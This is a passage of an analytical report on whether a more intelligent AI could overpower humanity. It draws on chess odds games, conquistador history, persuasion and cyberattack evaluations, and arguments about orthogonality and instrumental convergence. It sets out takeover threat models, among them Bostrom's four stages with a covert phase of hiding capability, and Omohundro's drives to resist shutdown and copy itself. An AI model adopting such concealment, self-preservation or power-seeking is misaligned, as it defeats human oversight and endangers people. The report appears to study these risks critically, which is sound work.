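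This calculation assumes that the same rule applies far outside the human range, which the data cannot confirm. If intelligence instead stopped adding power at three standard deviations above the mean, a mind at ten or twenty would have more power than about 91% of people, and some 700 million people would still have more power than it. Only about one person in 740 scores above three standard deviations, so data about people would look almost the same under either rule. The Swedish test is even less able to distinguish the two rules. Its top grade goes to the highest-scoring 4%, everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a bright engineer and the most intelligent man in the country can get the same grade.

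A careful study of chimpanzees might find that clever ones rise slightly higher in their group. Nobody could infer from this how humans, whose brains are about three times as large, would affect the forest.

### Whether intelligence matters more for groups

Much of the power in the world belongs to groups. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that your nation's average IQ matters much more than your own. One extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages within a country, while one extra point in the national average goes with roughly 6% higher income per person between countries. At those rates, a 15-point difference would go with about 16% more income for a person but about 140% more income per person for a nation.

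Garett Jones suggests several reasons. People who score higher tend to save more, which gives a country more capital. They are more likely to support policies that help the economy grow. They can run production processes in which one worker's mistake ruins everyone's work. They also cooperate more. Jones compared experiments at American colleges that used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points in their college's average score on the SAT, an entrance test. If he is right, studies of individuals miss most of the benefit of intelligence, because a person's intelligence also helps the people around them.

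The data on national IQ are weak. The best-known collection, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002, covers 185 countries, but they had test results for only 81 of them and estimated the rest from nearby countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies systematically in 2010 and got about 80, after including many higher-scoring samples that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a test designed in one country may not measure the same thing in another.

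International school tests provide better data and also show that countries with higher scores tend to be richer. But wealth also raises test scores, because it pays for schools, food and medicine. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Some of the 6% must therefore reflect the effect of income on scores, and nobody knows how much. Garett Jones's reasons for thinking that intelligence helps groups are plausible, but his numbers do not show how strong the effect is.

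In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Vinding draws a more cautious lesson from groups. He quotes Ramez Naam, a software engineer who regards companies such as Intel as superhuman intelligences that already exist. Thousands of Intel's engineers, working with computers, design chips that no person could design alone, and each generation of chips helps them design the next. Even so, Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, which is good evidence that self-improvement does not have to keep accelerating. But Intel improved only its engineers' tools, and it could not speed up their thinking or copy the best of them.

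### Brains or culture

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas assumes that humans dominate other animals because they have cleverer brains. In the simplest version of this view, human dominance comes from how well each individual can think. The main alternative explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people inherit from earlier generations and improve before passing them on.

Vinding offers a thought experiment that favours culture. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. He thinks later gains would be limited too, because most machines already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. The thought experiment shows how much of our present power lies in things that earlier people built. The argument about later gains is weaker, because people have often gained power by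 replacing a technology instead of perfecting it, as when railways replaced horses.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who crossed Australia in 1861 and ran out of food on the way back. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it without knowing the full procedure and grew weaker however much they ate. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's, but they could not work out in a few weeks what local people had learned over generations about living there.

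Henrich also has a simple model of why this happens. He imagines two large populations, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has a one in ten chance of inventing some useful tool alone, and each Butterfly has a one in a thousand chance. But a Genius has only one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten. Anyone who tries to learn the tool from a friend who has it succeeds half the time. People lack the tool only if they fail to invent it and also fail to learn it from every friend. In the long run, the share *x* who have it therefore satisfies

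*x* = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *sx*)^*k*

where *b* is the chance of inventing it alone, *k* is the number of friends and *s* is the chance that learning from a friend works. The answer is 18% for the Geniuses and 99.9% for the Butterflies. If the Butterflies had only one friend each, it would be 0.2%. Being able to learn from many others makes up for being a hundred times less inventive.

Experiments with apes support Henrich's emphasis on learning from others. In a study published in *Science* in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. This suggests that humans start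 out with a special talent for learning from each other, and that much of their other superiority comes later. Many of the chimpanzees were already adults, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them, so the results don't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about physical things. The tester was human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

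Vinding and the writer David Chapman also argue from history that if individual brains explained human power, it should have appeared much sooner. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of the time before that, they say, people with brains about as large as ours lived in small bands with simple tools and were not much more powerful than chimpanzees. The comparison understates the power of later hunter-gatherers, who crossed the sea to Australia about 50,000 years ago and hunted animals far larger than themselves, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. But the main point holds, since human power has grown enormously over the past 12,000 years without any matching growth in brain size.

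Culture could make humans powerful only because they had brains able to absorb it. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua was ahead of the boy in several respects at first, but she never learned to speak. Later chimpanzees learned some signs, but none joined human culture as any child does. They had access to it but could not absorb much of it. Brains and culture are therefore complements, like Amodei's pilots and planes, and neither alone explains what made humans powerful.

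### A culture of digital minds

Even if culture explains human power, a single brilliant machine could be more dangerous than a single brilliant explorer. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of our culture instead of rebuilding it. They could also form a culture of their own, with better ways of passing on knowledge than speech and books. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computing power increases. This report adds the comparisons with people in the last column.

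| Advantage | What it allows | People in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models take in several books in seconds | Reading one book takes hours |
| Processing speed | More computing power makes a system think faster, or think about more things in parallel | Nobody can speed up a brain much |
| Memory | Systems already memorise large parts of the internet, and their working memory can be far larger than ours | People forget most of what they read |
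| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running | A person has one brain for life |
| Exact copying | Operators can copy a system along with its memories, and pause or restart copies as needed | Training an expert takes more than 20 years |
| Sharing of experience | Identical systems can pool what each has learned, down to the raw adjustments from training | People have to explain what they know, and much gets lost |

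Exact copying and sharing matter most for Henrich's argument. In his model, the Geniuses do badly because they have few friends and copying often fails. If one machine's discovery can reach every other machine without loss, neither problem remains. The whole population has the tool as soon as any member invents it. Progress then depends on how often someone discovers something new, and the Geniuses are a hundred times better at that. Individual intelligence therefore looks unimportant in Henrich's model only when minds find it hard to learn from each other.

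The number of minds could grow quickly too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better hardware, more spending and more efficient programs, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, then for each AI system that can run today, more copies could run than there are people on Earth. Their more cautious estimate leaves out growth in spending and assumes that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $15,000 in eight years. There would be fewer systems if more capable ones each needed much more computing power, as they may. But Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of a superintelligence would eventually evolve much faster than ours.

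Digital minds also have weaknesses. Brains may need less energy to do the same work. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and express so little at a time, and that machines without this constraint may not learn to do so. Genewein and colleagues note that a system may learn less from a recording of another system's actions than from its own actions. Human culture also benefits from people trying different things, whereas a thousand copies of one mind may all miss the same idea. Developers could reduce this problem by training the copies differently, but that would make it harder for the copies to share what they learn.

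Our relationship with machines differs from chimpanzees' relationship with us because people can use tools they could never have invented, while chimpanzees cannot use human science at all. Vinding counts the gains from past computers as gains in what humans can do, and much of what a machine culture discovered could add to human power in the same way. Genewein and colleagues agree that faster computers also help people, but expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately. Humans would keep up only if the machines, or whoever controlled them, shared their discoveries and people could use those discoveries fast enough.

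### Which reading of "in proportion" fits

The evidence about individuals supports the weakest reading, that more intelligence brings some more power when everything else is equal. It gives little support to the claim that equal steps in intelligence bring equal gains, since results near the top differ even between Sweden and Finland. The history of our species fits the threshold reading much better. That threshold involved more than individual intelligence, because our ancestors had roughly our brains for hundreds of thousands of years before their power grew rapidly. They seem to have crossed it by becoming able to learn from each other well enough, and in large enough groups, to gain knowledge faster than they lost it.

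We cannot tell from human history whether there is a second threshold above human intelligence. Even without one, minds that accumulate knowledge much faster could far surpass humans. When European settlers with guns took land from hunter-gatherers, both sides had the same kind of brain, and much of the difference between them came from the knowledge and tools they had inherited.

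## When a more intelligent side meets a stronger one

A farmer who wants more wheat only has to improve on her last harvest, but a general has to do better than the opposing general. Bostrom draws the same distinction in *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence without opponents would need only some minimum level of ability, because it could build up the rest over time. Against opponents with other goals, its success would depend on how much more capable it was than they were.

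How much an advantage is worth depends on the contest. If one side has strength *a* and the other has strength *b*, economists often write the first side's chance of winning as

*a*^*m* / (*a*^*m* + *b*^*m*)

where *m* measures how far strength, rather than luck, decides the result. A side with 10% more strength wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 72% if it is 10, and 99% if it is 50. If *m* is zero, the contest is a coin toss and no advantage helps. The same small edge can therefore decide almost everything or nothing.

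Chess ratings use this formula with *m* = 1, and a player's strength grows tenfold with every 400 rating points. If a draw counts as half a win, a player with a 100-point lead should score 64%, and one with a 1,000-point lead should score 99.7%. Games at odds, in which the better player starts without some pieces, show how much material a given lead in skill can make up for.

### Chess with missing pieces

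The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing against Stockfish 14, a chess program rated about 3549. titotal is rated about 1100, so the rating formula gives titotal roughly a one in 1.3 million chance of winning when both sides start with all their pieces. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal drew a game, and titotal first won some 30 games after that.

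A rook is usually valued at five pawns and two bishops at six, which hardly explains such a large difference. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material. A resource that can't be used in time is worth much less than its nominal value.

When playing with an extra queen, titotal planned to exchange as many pieces as possible. Titotal started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. Once all the knights and bishops were gone, titotal had 27 points against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with.

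titotal concludes that at some level of disadvantage a task becomes too difficult, however intelligent the player. That must be right in the extreme case, since nobody can win with a bare king. But Stockfish is a poor test of where the limit lies. As commenters in the LessWrong thread *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out, it assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. It will not play a slightly worse move to tempt a weak player into a much bigger mistake, as a good human player would.

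The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have since built versions for playing at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) recounts two matches from 2024. In March the grandmaster David Navara played a version that mostly relied on Leela's ordinary training and started without a knight. He won six games, lost two and drew two. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, played a version specially trained for odds. He won one, lost six and drew seven. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that this training used a model of how people play, and that the program wins by exploiting human weaknesses. Much of its new strength against people therefore came from knowledge of how they play.

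Stronger players have also lost. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Nakamura drew the match in which Leela started without its queen, played with very little time on the clock. In blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the game, he lost 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook and 14 to 2 when it started without a knight.

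In 2026 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela Chess Zero project, offered $300 to the first strong player to beat a version of the chess engine that gives up its queen in exchange for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two time limits. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

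Humans do much better in slower games. In Jerusalem in November 2025, club players and masters with an average rating of 2166 played 31 games against Leela with an extra rook, 90 minutes on the clock and prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, for a performance rating of 2321. The same program had performed at 2909 in blitz against much stronger opponents. Leela moves quickly in both formats, so the difference of about 600 points comes mostly from the extra time people had to think. Under the rating formula, a player with a 600-point advantage is expected to win by 97 to 3.

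Kaufman has estimated how good a person must be to break even. The blitz figures, from March 2025, use ratings from the website Lichess, which run nearly 300 points higher than official ones at this level.

| Leela starts without | Rating needed in blitz (Lichess) | Rating needed in a long game (official) |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 2550 | no estimate |
| A rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| A knight | 3200 | 2600 |

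Few people reach a rating of 3050 on Lichess, and Magnus Carlsen was rated 3131 in March 2025. Based on these figures, he would lose a blitz match even with an extra knight.

Odds are also worth less to weaker players. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman puts the value of an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for a master, 600 for a good club player and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. In Jerusalem, nobody who played with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds, and some people who lost had reached 92%. A large advantage in resources wins only if its owner can avoid serious mistakes, so humans' greater resources would be worth less in a contest too complicated for them to follow.

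Results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength a little. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players move on to harder settings once they start winning, that they copy Leela's fast play, and that some resign too readily because the games don't count. The matches with prize money avoid most of these problems.

### Games with no room for skill

A child who has learned tic-tac-toe can draw with any opponent, even a perfect one. The game is so small that players soon learn the best moves, and more intelligence doesn't help after that. Chess leaves far more room for a smarter player to find better moves, but an opponent who is well ahead can remove much of that room by exchanging pieces.

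One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 normal games of chess, and lost every game against the chess engine Leela when it started without its queen. When Leela started without both bishops and both knights, the commenter drew once and then won, within about nine games. This handicap is larger than a queen, so material explains part of the difference. But the commenter explained the results by saying that Leela had too few pieces left to create complications, and that near the end it was possible to check each of its possible moves.

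A side with more resources and less skill should therefore prefer a simple contest, while the more skilled side should prefer a complicated one. Leela's human opponents found that it kept positions either blocked or chaotic. Turning off the power, as Turing suggested, is an attempt to make the contest as simple as possible. If people control the only switch, can reach it and know when to use it, the system may have no clever reply. A system that runs in many countries and has human supporters would face a much more complicated contest, which would suit it better.

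Some commenters on titotal's post think that even a small advantage in intelligence would decide a real-world conflict, because the real world offers so many more options than chess. Another replies that actions in the real world have very uncertain results, so an advantage may show only on average over many attempts. More options leave more room for a better plan, but we can't infer from them how reliably a better planner could carry it out.

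Chess also leaves out most of what happens in a real conflict. No player can recruit the opponent's bishop, hide a piece, build a new one or move several times in a row. titotal accepts that secrecy, technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side, but thinks the imbalance in resources could be far greater than a queen, especially if people caught a hostile AI early. The AI would then face the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and computers. A commenter objects that titotal assumes a foolish opponent, since a clever AI with few resources would cooperate, make allies and gather strength before anyone saw a conflict. The objection is sound, but such an AI would still be weak at first, so its success would depend on people not noticing the conflict for long enough.

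### What the conquistadors had

Small groups have occasionally defeated very large ones. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three such cases to argue that a small AI-led force might do the same. He stresses that the Europeans controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, quarrelled among themselves, and had technology and cunning that were better, but not vastly better. After readers pointed to the role of disease, he added that the lesson may apply only in times of chaos and disruption.

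Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He learned through interpreters, above all a woman called Malintzin, that many peoples resented the Mexica, who ruled from the island city of Tenochtitlan. He won over the Tlaxcalans, entered the city and captured its ruler, Moctezuma. But in June 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out and killed more than half of them. Smallpox then struck the city and killed Moctezuma's successor. When Cortés returned in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards, a small fleet for the lake, and tens of thousands of local allies. The city fell after a siege of about three months.

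Cortés used knowledge and weapons to enter Tenochtitlan, but they were not enough to hold it. His knowledge helped him most in finding allies, who then did most of the fighting. They already hated the Mexica for reasons Cortés could not have created. Smallpox killed many of his allies as well as many Mexica, and disrupted the leadership of the Mexica and their neighbours, but left the Spaniards mostly unharmed.

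Knowledge made a clearer difference when Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Pizarro knew that Cortés had seized a ruler in Mexico. Atahualpa knew nothing of what had happened there, and he came to their meeting with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Horses and steel let the Spaniards kill many people without losing a man. But an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor a few years earlier and helped start a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won. Many supporters of the losing side joined the Spaniards, as did peoples the Inca had conquered.

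Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, helps separate the effect of disease from other factors, because disease gave the Portuguese no advantage in Asia. Albuquerque took the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men, although the defenders also had guns. The Portuguese had better ships and could choose where to attack, so they seized ports and taxed trade across the Indian Ocean, but they did not conquer the large states inland. This suggests that modest advantages in technology and experience can be enough to seize key points, but that ruling millions of people required either a disaster on the other side or many local allies.

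Many similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same weapons and knowledge as Cortés, and four survived. Anyone who looked only at famous victories would greatly overestimate a small force's chances.

Since both sides had the same kind of brain, none of these cases shows what greater intelligence can do. They support a later step in the argument, that a side with better knowledge and technology can gain power over a much larger one. But the Europeans began with ships, steel and men who obeyed orders. An AI system would have to acquire its equivalents or receive them from people.

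### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom describes how an AI might acquire them. He lists six strategically important tasks and says that a system that is good enough at one has a "superpower". A full superintelligence would have all six. Each also requires some access, which his list leaves out but the last column shows.

| Superpower | What it would allow | Access it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | Computing power and a way to change its own program |
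| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and outwitting opponents | Information about those opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, or persuading people to release it | People who will listen |
| Hacking | Taking over computers and stealing money or data | A connection to vulnerable systems |
| Technology research | Designing weapons, surveillance and machines | Laboratories and factories |
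| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy everything else | Customers and a means of holding money |

Hacking, persuasion and earning money are also ways to gain access, so they answer the objection that intelligence is useless without resources. This holds only if the system already has enough access to do one of the three.

Bostrom then sketches a takeover in four stages. At first, the developers do most of the work of improving the AI. Next, the AI becomes better at AI design than they are, improves itself rapidly and gains the other superpowers. It then prepares in secret, hiding how capable it is while it gathers resources. Finally, it acts openly, because nobody can stop it any more.

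By that point it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world completely. Whether any AI gets this far ahead depends on how fast it improves and how far behind its rivals are. Suppose the leading system's ability doubles at a steady rate and a rival follows the same path six months later. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. Bostrom therefore thinks a single winner is likely if AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, and that several powerful systems are more likely if this takes decades.

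But a lead in ability does not immediately give a lead in power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom suggests that an AI in a similar position might have fewer doubts and scruples than a government. But the United States may not have been able to take over anyway, since it had few bombs and would have needed to occupy the places it defeated. An AI preparing to take over would also face people with systems almost as good as the leading one to help them watch for it.

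*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as separate conditions for this kind of catastrophe. It warns that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path. The secret stage seems the most doubtful of Bostrom's four, because the AI must be strong enough to gather resources around the world but still weak enough for people to stop it if they notice. A system that got through this stage very quickly would run less risk of being stopped, but it would have less time to build anything physical.

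### Grace's doubts about power

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, disputes several steps in the case for existential risk, including the claim that AI somewhat more capable than humans could overpower humanity. Like Henrich, she thinks that people owe most of their power to the society around them. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann. So, she argues, we should not expect a system slightly better than one person to do what a whole society does.

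She argues that people have reason to distrust AI systems because they do not understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. An employer may therefore prefer a person with good software, even if an independent AI would do the job slightly better. She thinks this distrust slows AI down, but accepts that a large enough gain would outweigh it. Competition weakens this effect, because a firm that takes the risk may beat one that doesn't, and programmers already let autonomous agents change their code. Distrust would also matter less once AI systems ran businesses and dealt mainly with each other, but somebody would first have to let them own or run those businesses, and a government could refuse.

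Grace uses "headroom" to mean how far anyone could improve on human performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, and forks are already about as good as they can be. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in general but thinks the question is open. In competitive tasks there is always room to beat an opponent, but neither side gains if both improve equally, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

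That is reassuring only if AI systems are available to both sides and stay loyal to the people they work for. Experts can also badly misjudge how much room for improvement remains, even in a game like chess, whose rules had not changed and which good players had studied for centuries. Kaufman recalls that about ten years ago, the best chess program was roughly level with ordinary grandmasters in blitz when it started the game without one of its knights. He writes that people would have taken it as a joke if anyone had suggested that a program might one day give them a queen.

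Grace also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages such as money, allies and social standing. She points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and that the high-IQ society Mensa is not a major force in the world. She considers the objection that people are too alike in ability for such comparisons to show much, and replies that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart. But much of that gap comes from practice, so it is weak evidence of how widely people differ in general intelligence.

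Grace illustrates her theoretical doubt with two characters: Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who has more of everything else. She asks why Charlotte should end up with more control. One possible answer is that Charlotte's control grows faster. Suppose David starts with a thousand times as much control as Charlotte, and that his doubles every ten years while hers doubles every year. She overtakes him after about 11 years. Her intelligence need not outweigh his resources at the start, as long as it makes her control grow faster and he leaves her alone. If he notices after five years, when he still has over 40 times as much control, he can probably stop her.

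Grace also points out that AI would probably be competing against people with the latest AI tools, not against people on their own. The remaining gap may be small for large, slow tasks such as science, where stopping to consult a tool takes relatively little time. It would be larger in fast exchanges, where a person only slows the machine down. Much also depends on how much AI there is. If all the AI in the world amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann, it could not take over, but the equivalent of a million human civilisations probably could.

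Most of these arguments give better reason to think that AI would gain power slowly than that it never would. If groups achieve more than individuals, AI systems can form groups too, and digital minds have advantages in copying and sharing. A slow change would still help humans a lot, because David's position is strong for as long as he has time to act. Grace regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

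### Persuasion

Researchers have now measured two of Bostrom's superpowers, social manipulation and hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people who tried to change someone's view of a policy in a written conversation. Some were randomly chosen online workers, and others were workers who had done well in a persuasion tournament. The toughest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had each reached at least one semifinal at a big international tournament.

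The debaters had good conditions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, and every other group had to use the same ones. They researched these policies beforehand for about eight hours on average, at £30 an hour, and earned bonuses for success. Compared with a control group, they moved attitudes by 8.3 percentage points. AI moved attitudes by 4.6 points more (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), for a total of about 13 points, or roughly one and a half times the debaters' effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

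Because the experiment gave AI and the debaters the same access to a listener, the gap between them reflects ability. Part of the gap may come from speed, since a machine can recall and type out facts much faster than a person, and earlier research found that conversations full of facts are especially persuasive. Writing also removes some human advantages, such as a friendly face or a long acquaintance.

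Listeners would be harder to reach outside an experiment. If each point of attitude change became a point of vote share, which is a generous assumption, and one voter in ten had such a conversation, an AI campaign would gain about half a percentage point more than a campaign with equally many elite debaters. That would decide only a very close election. AI's larger advantage may be the number of conversations it can hold, since no campaign could hire millions of champion debaters, but an opposing campaign could use AI too. Changing a voter's opinion of a policy is also much easier than persuading an official to hand over authority that she has good reason to keep.

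### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out long cyberattacks. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's computer network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

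AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

An increase from 16 steps to 22 is moderate, but only the second model gained control of the whole network. Steady improvement can produce such a jump. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attack, a model that succeeds at each step with probability *p* completes the attack with probability *p*^32. That is 3% if *p* is 90% and 19% if *p* is 95%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the chance of completing the attack, from 30% to 60%.

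The real steps surely differ in difficulty, and with only ten attempts the rise from three successes to six could be luck. An attacker who gets only halfway can still do harm, for example by stealing files. But many plans against an opponent depend on a long series of steps that must all work. A system that fails one step in ten may look harmless, then become dangerous after a seemingly small improvement.

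The same arithmetic helps defenders. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring. If defenders had a 10% chance of catching and stopping the attacker at each step, a success rate of 60% would fall to about 2%. But an attacker that can run many copies could target 50 similar companies, and with a 2% chance against each, it would probably get into at least one.

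AISI also supplied the tools and computing power, and the model was allowed to attack. The model contributed the kind of skill that human experts have, but at a speed and in quantities they cannot match. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, so such skills also work beyond simulations. But those agents, too, started with computers and tools that the companies had given them.

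## What the power would be used for

A program that can take over a company's network could rob the company or repair its defences, depending on its goal. If greater knowledge reliably led a mind to want better things, people might have little to fear from one that knew far more than they do. If it doesn't, such a mind could use its power for almost anything.

### Whether knowledge improves aims

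If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, even a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Gallow's examples in *Instrumental Divergence* are superintelligences that want nothing more than to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

The thesis fits well with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Acting takes both a belief about how things are and a desire for them to be a certain way. Two people may agree that a storm is coming, and one closes the windows while the other goes out to watch. Evidence about the storm could show that their belief is wrong, but it couldn't show that enjoying storms is a mistake. Hume wrote that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

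People often change what they want when they learn something. A woman who visits a slaughterhouse may stop eating meat. A Humean would say that she already cared about suffering and only learned where it happens. On this view, a mind that cared only about paperclips could learn every fact in the world and get better at making them, but it would not come to want anything else.

Philosophers from Plato to Kant have tied acting well to knowledge or reason. Plato's Socrates argued that anyone who really knows what is best does it. In a modern version of this view, moral truths are as objective as those of mathematics, and fully grasping that torture is wrong motivates anyone not to torture. On this view, a superintelligence should discover moral truths and act on them, because it would be better than humans at discovering truths in general.

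That is reassuring only if there are moral truths, a mind that doesn't already care about morality can discover them, and grasping them would move it strongly enough to override its other goals. What they require must also be good for humans. If the true morality gives equal weight to the welfare of every creature that can feel, a powerful mind that followed it might close our farms, or give our resources to beings who would get more happiness out of them.

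Defenders of orthogonality have an easier task because they claim only that certain combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. One clear example of a mind that knows what is right and doesn't care would strongly support their case. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. A follower of Socrates can reply that these men know only which acts other people call wrong. This reply is hard to refute, but it makes his theory useless for prediction, because we could tell whether a machine had truly grasped a moral truth only by waiting to see how it behaved.

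Bostrom also argues that even if moral truths would move anyone who fully understood them, a system might be superb at prediction and planning but lack the faculty needed to fully understand them. If intelligence means efficiency in reaching correct conclusions, such a system would have a gap in its intelligence, but that need not make it less powerful, just as a colour-blind physicist can design an excellent camera.

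I think orthogonality is probably true as a claim about what is possible, but it is very weak evidence about what developers will build. Gallow notes that a system trained for some task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things it could want, though he sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgments, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would fail to see why disempowering humanity is wrong. It might see this and not be moved, but he thinks that claim also needs an argument.

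### Means that suit most ends

Someone who doesn't know a mind's final goal may still be able to predict some of what it will do to reach it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources. It would do this even without a survival instinct or greed, because a robot that is switched off can't win games, and more computing power helps it find better moves. It would also resist a programmer who wanted to make it prefer draughts, since it would then win less at chess.

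Bostrom generalized this in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. He listed five things that would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Gallow objects to that inference. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on the effort and risk involved and on what else one could be doing. If a superintelligence wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time it spent on conquering the world would delay the milk.

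The milk example is convincing for small, urgent tasks, but less so for goals with no natural end, such as winning as many chess games as possible, because resources acquired early stay useful for a long time. Informal examples can't show which case is typical, so several researchers have tried to make the thesis precise enough to prove.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model the world as a set of states that an agent moves between, and a goal as a rule that gives each state a reward. For a state *s*, they define

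POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average over goals of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

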